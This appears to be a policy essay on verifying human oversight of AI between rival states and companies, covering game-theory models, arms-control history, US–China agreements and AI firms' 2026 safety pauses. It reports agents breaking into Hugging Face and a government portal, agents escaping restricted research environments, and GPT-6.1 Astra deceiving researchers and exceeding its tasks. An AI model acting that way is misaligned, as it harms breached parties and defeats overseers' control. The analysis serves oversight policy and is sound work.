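Embedded evaluators could look up which agents are allowed to act without approval, watch people review the agents' work, and ask staff what happens when a deadline is close. They could plant errors without warning and see whether anyone is punished for stopping a release. They would also notice when a company changed its procedures between formal audits.

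An evaluator who is always on site can catch far more lapses in oversight than an inspector who visits occasionally. Suppose a company skips human review on 30 scattered days a year, whenever it is in a hurry. An inspector who makes four surprise one-day visits that year has about a 29% chance of arriving on at least one of those days. Announced visits would probably catch none. An evaluator who works there every day could notice all 30, provided the company gives access to the right teams.

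A rival would then want to know whom the evaluators work for. If the company chooses and pays them, they may hesitate to criticise it. If they answer to the company's own government, a rival government will suspect that they would keep quiet about a violation that helped their country. The rival would most trust evaluators it had chosen itself, but the company would see them as spies with access to its most secret work, which is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

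Safeguards can limit what an inspection reveals. Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades with an escort from the host country always beside them. The two sides could agree that evaluators may report only whether a company met a specific requirement and how many cases they checked. Daley wants a system that lets the inspected side verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. But tighter limits on what evaluators may report make a rival rely more on their judgement.

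By late 2026, AI companies and outside reviewers had taken some useful first steps, but none that would satisfy a suspicious government. Some companies had promised to admit embedded evaluators. METR had publicly criticized Anthropic's staff survey, showing that an outside reviewer can disagree with a company. Anthropic had also published figures on how often its monitor blocks an agent, though rivals had no way to verify them. No government appears to have placed an evaluator inside a rival country's AI company, or to have obtained the right to do so.

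Auditors, whether hired by a company or required by law, are better suited to checking decisions that leave written records. They can check who approved a model's release, what test results that person had, and whether the approval came before the release. A company could forge these records, but it would need accomplices, any of whom might become a whistleblower. An auditor who visits once a year will learn much less about how carefully people supervise AI agents day to day.

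Incident reports are even harder to interpret. A company that reports ten incidents may have worse oversight than one that reports none, or it may be the only one looking for incidents. Reports are most convincing when an outsider also noticed the incident, such as when an agent broke into somebody else's computers. A rival can then compare the company's account with the victim's. Nobody outside the company can make that comparison for a dangerous action that a reviewer stopped in time, or for one that a reviewer missed but that hasn't yet done any harm.

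### What a rival could check now

States could already check compliance with rules about large physical objects if they agreed to admit inspectors. Inspectors could confirm that a base has no armed drones of a banned size, or count the chips in a declared data centre. States could also start using whistleblowers and interviews quickly, and these can provide evidence about human oversight as well as hardware. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers would be good at revealing whether most employees follow security practices that plainly affect their daily work. Whistleblowers should also be able to reveal whether a company has dropped a rule that engineers must approve an agent's risky actions, because hundreds of people would notice the change. They would be less useful for checking a secret project with ten staff.

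After some years of development, rivals might be able to confirm that a state had declared all its large training runs, or that the model it released was the one it had tested. Sealed records could show that someone at a console had ordered a particular drone attack, at least for registered weapons whose records survived. In August 2026, Daley still considered it conjecture that anyone could monitor frontier computing without exposing secrets to a hostile state. A check would also have to be fast, since a rival that learns of a violation months later may already have lost the advantage it hoped to protect.

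No technology now in development would let a rival confirm that an operator understood what he was approving or felt free to refuse. Embedded evaluators could gather evidence about both, but a rival would have to trust them. A rival also could not rule out that a small group was secretly running a trained model without supervision, since this might take only a few machines. A state that demands proof of these things before accepting limits will therefore never accept any. A state willing to accept weaker evidence can still ask for rules with visible consequences, such as a human signature before each release or a minimum number of reviewers on duty, though it must accept that some of the signatures will mean very little.

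## When states keep a rule that rivals may drop

How much evidence a state needs that its rivals are following a rule depends on why it follows the rule itself. It may follow the rule whatever others do, because it thinks the forbidden act is wrong. It may follow the rule only as long as its rivals do. Or it may follow the rule because breaking it would do the state more harm than good, as when an army tests its weapons so that they don't fire on its own troops. That army doesn't need to know whether the enemy tests its weapons too, so verification matters mainly when a state's restraint depends on its rivals' restraint.

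Restraint in war has usually been conditional. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent's violation, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Britain, France and the Soviet Union stated their condition in advance, declaring before they ratified the 1925 protocol against poison gas that it would stop binding them if another country broke it.

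### How soon cheating must come to light

Game theorists study conditional restraint as a repeated game. Suppose two states choose every quarter whether to keep a rule. If both keep it, each receives a benefit R. If both break it, each receives a smaller benefit P. A state that breaks it alone receives T, the largest of the three. It takes k quarters to detect that a state has broken the rule, and each state threatens to stop keeping it for good once it detects that the other has broken it.

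The states also value later benefits less than immediate ones. The discount factor δ is the value today of a benefit of 1 next quarter. If δ is 0.9, a benefit a year away is worth about two-thirds as much as the same benefit now.

A state that always keeps the rule receives R every quarter, worth R ÷ (1 − δ) in total. A defector receives T for k quarters and P from then on. Keeping the rule pays at least as well if

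*δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, the rule can last if rivals detect a defection within six quarters. Keeping the rule is worth 30 in total, while defecting is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six quarters and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven. If T rises to 9, the right-hand side becomes 0.75, and rivals must detect a defection within two quarters for the rule to last.

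An arrangement can also end because of an unrelated quarrel. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to reopen it until November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If such a quarrel had a 10% chance of ending the arrangement each quarter, the states would care less about its future benefits. The discount factor would in effect fall from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With T = 5, rivals would then have three quarters to detect a defection instead of six.

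Mistakes can also end restraint. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. If each of two states had a 5% chance per quarter of breaking a rule by accident, they would have only about a 13% chance of avoiding a violation for five years. They would need a way to explain accidents, or a milder response than giving up the rule for good.

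### A lead that nobody can reverse

The repeated game cannot sustain a rule if a state expects defection to put it so far ahead that its rival can never catch up. Even if the rival notices and stops complying, the defector keeps receiving T instead of falling back to P. Since T is larger than R, defecting is the better choice however patient the state is and however soon its rival notices, unless the rival can stop it before it gains anything. A state that expects its rival to reason this way has a motive to defect first, even if it would prefer that both kept the rule.

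Few officials would be certain of a permanent lead. If p is the chance that the lead lasts for ever, the condition becomes

*δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / ((1 − p) × (T − P))*

With the same R, P and δ as before, this gives the following deadlines for detecting a defection:

| Benefit of defecting alone (T) | No chance of a permanent lead | 10% chance | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 quarters | 5 quarters | 3 quarters | Rule fails |
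| 9 | 2 quarters | 1 quarter | Rule fails | Rule fails |

A state can therefore have reason to defect while thinking that a permanent lead is unlikely.

The best argument for expecting a large lead in AI is that research gains may compound, turning a few months' advantage into a lead of several generations. So far, though, leads have been short, with a median of about seven weeks on Epoch AI's index. Rivals can also copy each other's models. Lamberth and Scharre note that open-source equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to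 curb China's AI development* (2026). But these examples mostly concern models that outsiders could use, and a company that kept its best model for its own research would be harder to copy.

Even a very large lead need not be permanent. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own. To make an AI lead permanent, a state would probably have to use it to stop its rival from catching up, for instance by disabling the rival's data centres. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming could threaten war. On present evidence, a 25% chance that a lead of a few months becomes permanent looks too high, though nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance. It would be higher if the lead compounded strongly.

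Leaders' beliefs matter more here than the true figure. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A Chinese government that believes this has less reason to fear permanent defeat and less reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

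### Lasers, mines and nuclear launch

Lamberth and Scharre describe when arms control tends to succeed. States are more willing to limit a weapon that seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising, and less willing if it is very useful in war. They must also fear that a rival will respond to a violation with one of its own. Even willing states need a clear rule, enough control over their own forces to avoid breaking it by accident, and a way to check that others are complying. It helps if only a few countries have to agree. Whether the agreement is legally binding seems to matter little.

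Blinding lasers were a fairly easy case. A 1995 protocol to the CCW bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban protected soldiers' sight, and armies gave up little because they had not come to rely on these lasers. It depends on what a laser is designed to do, not its power, so armies could keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

Without inspections, outsiders would struggle to establish whether a laser was designed to blind people, though widespread use would leave blinded soldiers whom doctors could examine. States gain little by breaking the ban on blinding lasers, so its success is weak evidence that they will give up something valuable without verification.

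Anti-personnel mines became more valuable after states banned them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, produce or stockpile them. Russia never joined, but its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland did. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the five governments concluded that they might need mines to slow an attack. They gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, and by late February 2026 all five had left.

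The five countries had kept the rule for humanitarian reasons, and probably also because a land invasion seemed unlikely. They had never made their restraint conditional on Russia's. When an invasion seemed more likely, they expected to lose much more by keeping the rule, so they dropped it. Verification had not failed. The treaty has no routine inspections, but members report on the destruction of their stockpiles, and Russia was openly laying mines in Ukraine.

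More than 150 countries remain in the mine ban treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, said in 2025 that it would stay, so a dangerous neighbour does not by itself make a state withdraw. Lamberth and Scharre, writing before the withdrawals, counted the treaty as a success, partly because it forbids the weapon in all circumstances. The withdrawals suggest that a simple rule is not enough to keep states in a ban when the weapon becomes useful again.

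The treaty's exit clause also gave governments a reason to leave in peacetime if they thought they might someday need mines. A member can leave on six months' notice, but its withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing.

Nuclear launch is the most serious of these cases, and the one where states give up the least by showing restraint, since neither side would want a machine to start a nuclear war. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* recounts that Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and bring retaliation on the country that made it. A country would be most tempted to drop the rule if it feared a surprise attack on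 its leaders and wanted a system that could retaliate without them.

Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state probably could not observe whether an adversary was keeping limits on AI in nuclear command and control. They also note that the United States had already published a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in its 2022 nuclear policy review, two years before the agreement with Xi. The American commitment therefore did not depend on China's. A government can keep such limits for its own safety, so the agreement shows little about whether it would give up a useful weapon or slow its AI research.

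Human oversight of frontier AI meets some of Lamberth and Scharre's conditions. The United States and China lead the field, so an agreement between two governments would cover much of it, and an AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it. But more capable AI is extremely valuable, governments have no agreed definition of adequate oversight, and companies hold much of the evidence. Accidents are also likely. VOA reports that OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to Australia, a government health data portal. A foreign government could have mistaken either incident for a deliberate attack.

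### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US–China agreements of 2026 deal mainly with such accidents. In May, Trump and Xi decided to start a government dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* reports that officials held a first exchange in the United States as part of trade consultations. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November.

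The two governments gave the dialogue different names. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise almost identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "SI". The difference hardly matters for talks, but a binding rule would need more precise wording than the two governments have yet managed.

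An incident channel could help prevent a repeat of August 1940. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end.

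A channel between the two countries does not require anyone to supervise an AI agent, and a government could use it to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. It would be more useful if the countries later agreed to require oversight, because they could then discuss an apparent violation before giving up the rule.

American and Chinese defence officials are working on a related problem, crisis communication. Their working group first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement, UA.News reports.

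Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described went further than the dialogue. He later put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

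The narrower promise would allow a general to order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. It could even permit the "completely autonomous systems" that the US targeting doctrine says forces may have to adopt. An army would give up almost nothing by keeping the promise, since generals already decide when to launch major operations.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should cooperate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention a joint commitment on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. A state that wanted to respond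 to a violation would first have to establish what the other side had promised.

Bessent also said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". But three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two governments may keep the agreement separate from the chip dispute, but the suspended hotline shows that an unrelated dispute can interrupt even a channel meant for emergencies.

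### Both governments on slowing down

A government could offer to slow its AI companies if its rival did the same. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and argued that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. But he also wanted the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China, warning that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. KPBS reports that China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

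Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he called for "open and inclusive development" but did not say whether China would slow down if American companies did. Beijing may have suspected that Amodei wanted to preserve an American lead, since Chinese companies would have had to slow down while still lacking the best chips.

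Trump rejected the idea more directly. He called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports. A month earlier he had claimed that the country was "way ahead of number two", according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*. The two statements are consistent only if a large lead can disappear quickly. If so, leads in AI are reversible, which weakens the strongest reason for thinking that conditional restraint must fail.

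Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Talks commit the leading country to little, but a mutual slowdown could take away an advantage it expects to keep.

### Whether talk of a race makes defection more likely

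Some critics think officials and companies exaggerate the race and so help create it. If American leaders keep hearing that China will never accept limits, they will see no point in offering any. Chinese leaders then watch the United States speed up and conclude the same about Americans. Lamberth and Scharre warn that rhetoric about military AI, much of which may not match actual military spending, could itself hinder arms control. They add that believing AI is superhumanly precise or reliable can make officials worry less about its dangers.

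Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, American intelligence had established that the United States was ahead, but the country kept expanding its missile force.

The reply is that the competition is real, whatever people call it. KPBS reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable. The United States restricts chip sales because it expects those sales to affect the balance of power. Softer language would not remove the advantage a state gains by dropping a rule while others keep it. Bessent argues that a technological lead is also the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a country that plays down the race may be badly prepared. Alarm can also help diplomacy, because leaders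 who fear losing control of a race have a reason to negotiate.

The repeated game shows that talk of a race is likely to do harm when defections take a long time to detect. Take the earlier case with T = 5, and suppose that a state receives 0 in any quarter when it keeps the rule alone and does not know whether its rival will keep it. If the state would detect a defection within one quarter, starting by keeping the rule gains it 16 overall if the rival does the same and loses it 1 if the rival does not. It should therefore start by keeping the rule even if it sees just a 6% chance that the rival will comply. If detection takes a year, the possible gain falls to 6.2 and the possible loss rises to 3.4, so the state needs to see a chance of about 36%.

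A leader who comes to believe that a rival has only a 20% chance of keeping the rule should still try it if detecting a violation takes three months, but not if it takes a year. Rivals would usually be slow to discover that a company had stopped supervising its AI agents, so exaggerated claims about a race could easily prevent an agreement on human oversight that both countries would have kept.

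## How AI companies' own oversight commitments have held up

Like states, AI companies have to guess how careful their rivals are. They also write most of the rules for supervising their own models. Since 2025, several have loosened their written promises, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their most valuable work.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

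A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill decides the race and skimping on precautions gains a team little.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance at

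*s = μ / (e × n)*

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With *μ* = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *μ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

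Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when capabilities are unknown. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader only 0.1 ahead of a rival, with an enmity of 1, will therefore run a 90% risk of disaster.

Knowing how careful a rival is may have the opposite effect. Armstrong and colleagues did not vary this kind of knowledge, but their model can illustrate it. Suppose two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, know nothing about capabilities. Each settles on a safety of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25, although both would get 0.5 if they stayed completely safe. If a team knows its rival is completely safe, cutting its own safety to about 0.82 raises its payoff only from 0.5 to 0.54. If it believes its rival has dropped to 0.5, staying completely safe rather than matching it halves its payoff, from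 0.25 to 0.125. Proof that a rival is careful therefore removes most of the pressure to cut corners, but proof that it is careless adds to it.

Later papers disagree about whether fear of disaster would stop such a race. Investors normally wait when a mistake would be very costly, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. The players in its model deploy early however large the catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is in a racer's own interest, arguing that it increases several risks, that racers may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

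### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards it requires when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A clause added in April 2025 lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in one of these areas if another developer releases a model at either level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

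Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's conditions for doing so address part of this criticism, but they leave the company a lot of discretion. Suppose a rival's careless release has raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 1% to 5%. OpenAI could argue that loosening its own safeguards would add only 0.4 percentage points, which is small next to the 4 already added. If five companies reasoned this way, together they would add 2 points. OpenAI must also stay more careful than the rival, but that is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards.

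OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without involving the company's internal safety advisory group. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change under the clause.

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It gave up that promise for a weaker one in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February. The new version separates what the company will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises, for example, to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons and to publish a risk report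 every three to six months. But it says of its more ambitious recommendations for the industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it acted before a rival had forced it to choose. Earlier versions of the policy had also warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

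In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic still promises delays in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are closely matched and some of them are careless or secretive, which is when a company would be most tempted to skimp on safety.

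OpenAI's policy requires it to keep its safeguards until it confirms that a rival's are weaker, whereas Anthropic's requires a delay only once it has evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are being careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Because companies can verify little about each other, OpenAI's policy would usually keep a safeguard in place, while Anthropic's would usually not require a delay. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026 and kept the appendix.

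Google dropped a simpler promise in February 2025, although the promise had no release clause. It had pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. When Google removed the pledge, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote about global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

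### What stopped in 2026, and for how long

OpenAI's pauses began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic's main delay is less well documented. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic decided to delay pretraining new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

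| What the company stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer | Training resumed with more monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Both resumed on 1 October |
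| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of new frontier models | Six weeks | Unclear |

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, during the September pause.

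The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and they found several ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the company fixed these flaws before it resumed training. Both outlets reported the resumption on 24 October, more than three weeks after it happened, so a rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did may not have known when to resume training.

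OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The replacement came out about two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release date, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended.

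It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The framework required it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August, the company concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It paused much of the work on Astra but allowed some training and evaluations that met its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and the company released the model within days. OpenAI could reasonably claim that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. But in about four weeks it had also written the standard, decided when the rule applied and judged its own compliance.

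Some of the new safeguards may take more capacity from OpenAI over time than the pauses did. The company estimates that its expanded monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If 120,000 chips were available for such activity, 20,000 would be used for monitoring, a loss of one-sixth for as long as the rule lasts. By comparison, a two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. When the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

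OpenAI also tightened its written requirements. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it aspires to develop these documents into "safety cases", the detailed arguments from evidence that aviation and nuclear power companies use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that models now need a safety review before each new stage of development, and acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases.

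### The promise to let evaluators in

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began to keep its promise about a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six team members have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has waived its right to block what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It may request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may publicly describe what it removed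 and whether it agreed with the removal.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But bank inspectors work for the state, whereas Anthropic chose its own evaluator, METR. So far, no other evaluator has this much access. Organisations at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

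OpenAI did not sign its agreements with outside evaluators until 16 November, and it offered less access. The agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce each cover particular tasks. Apollo Research, for example, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI says that access depends on "what each evaluation needs" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI describes them as a first phase, so it may still keep the promise in full.

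Evaluators with narrow access can miss problems that appear early in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo Research would benefit from more access, but it is right about when the incident arose.

Competition pushed towards more oversight in this case, since OpenAI made its promise in response to Anthropic's. The promise was also easy to keep, because a few evaluators use little computing power and need not delay a release unless they find something serious.

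Around the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed each set capability threshold. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, and better models score lower.

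OpenAI also published its models' perplexity over time. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. In the race model, publishing capabilities could make matters worse by showing a leader that its rivals are close. The proposal would be more reassuring if companies also had to prove to each other that their safeguards worked.

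### Sacrifice or self-interest

OpenAI says its pause set it back against competitors, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. In August, it had described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models become more capable, and not only a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

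The pauses may still have been in OpenAI's interest. By September it had suffered one serious breach, and another could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and a longer interruption. During the pause, its agents found security flaws that the company would have had to fix eventually. GPT-6.1 Astra was also a poor product for anyone who wanted an agent to stay within its permissions. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same choices, though it would probably have preferred to make them before the first breach.

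Anthropic's six-week delay looks more like a sacrifice, because the company says it decided on it independently of any security incident. Anthropic has not published enough about the delay for outsiders to judge what it gave up.

There is no good public evidence that a rival used any of the pauses to get ahead. A competitor's new model in the autumn would prove little, since its developers would have started work on it long before. Better evidence would be a rival speeding up a training run or launching a model early after learning of a pause. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If so, the delays did not leave OpenAI far behind, but one comparison that the company chose to publicise is weak evidence.

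The pauses were also a mild test of the companies' commitments, because they were short and the two leading companies both slowed some of their work that year. Neither had to hold back for six months while a close rival continued at full speed.

### Who writes the rule

Weapons manufacturers rarely face this test, because the military that buys a weapon usually decides how much human control it needs. A manufacturer can build a drone like the Altius to work in several modes and let the customer choose. It gains nothing by removing human control that the customer requires, and it risks losing the customer if it demands more than the customer wants, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

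A supplier that refuses to take part usually cannot change the military's rule on human control of weapons. When Google left the Pentagon's drone-footage project, other companies continued the work. Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons governed only its own conduct, so dropping it later probably mattered less for human control than a change to the Pentagon's directive would.

A frontier AI company builds the model, writes the oversight requirement, and is often the first to use the model for real work. It therefore has to enforce a rule against its own commercial interest. By contrast, the Pentagon separates the officials who approve an autonomous weapon from the company that sells it. An AI company can, however, stop its own work quickly. OpenAI suspended its training runs without having to negotiate with a supplier or wait for a government review.

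### For and against release clauses

Supporters of release clauses can defend the clauses as honest, because a company misleads the public if it promises never to loosen its rules but expects to do so when a rival pulls ahead. With a clause, people know what to expect, and OpenAI's also requires a public announcement. Google's experience shows that a company may abandon even an unconditional promise.

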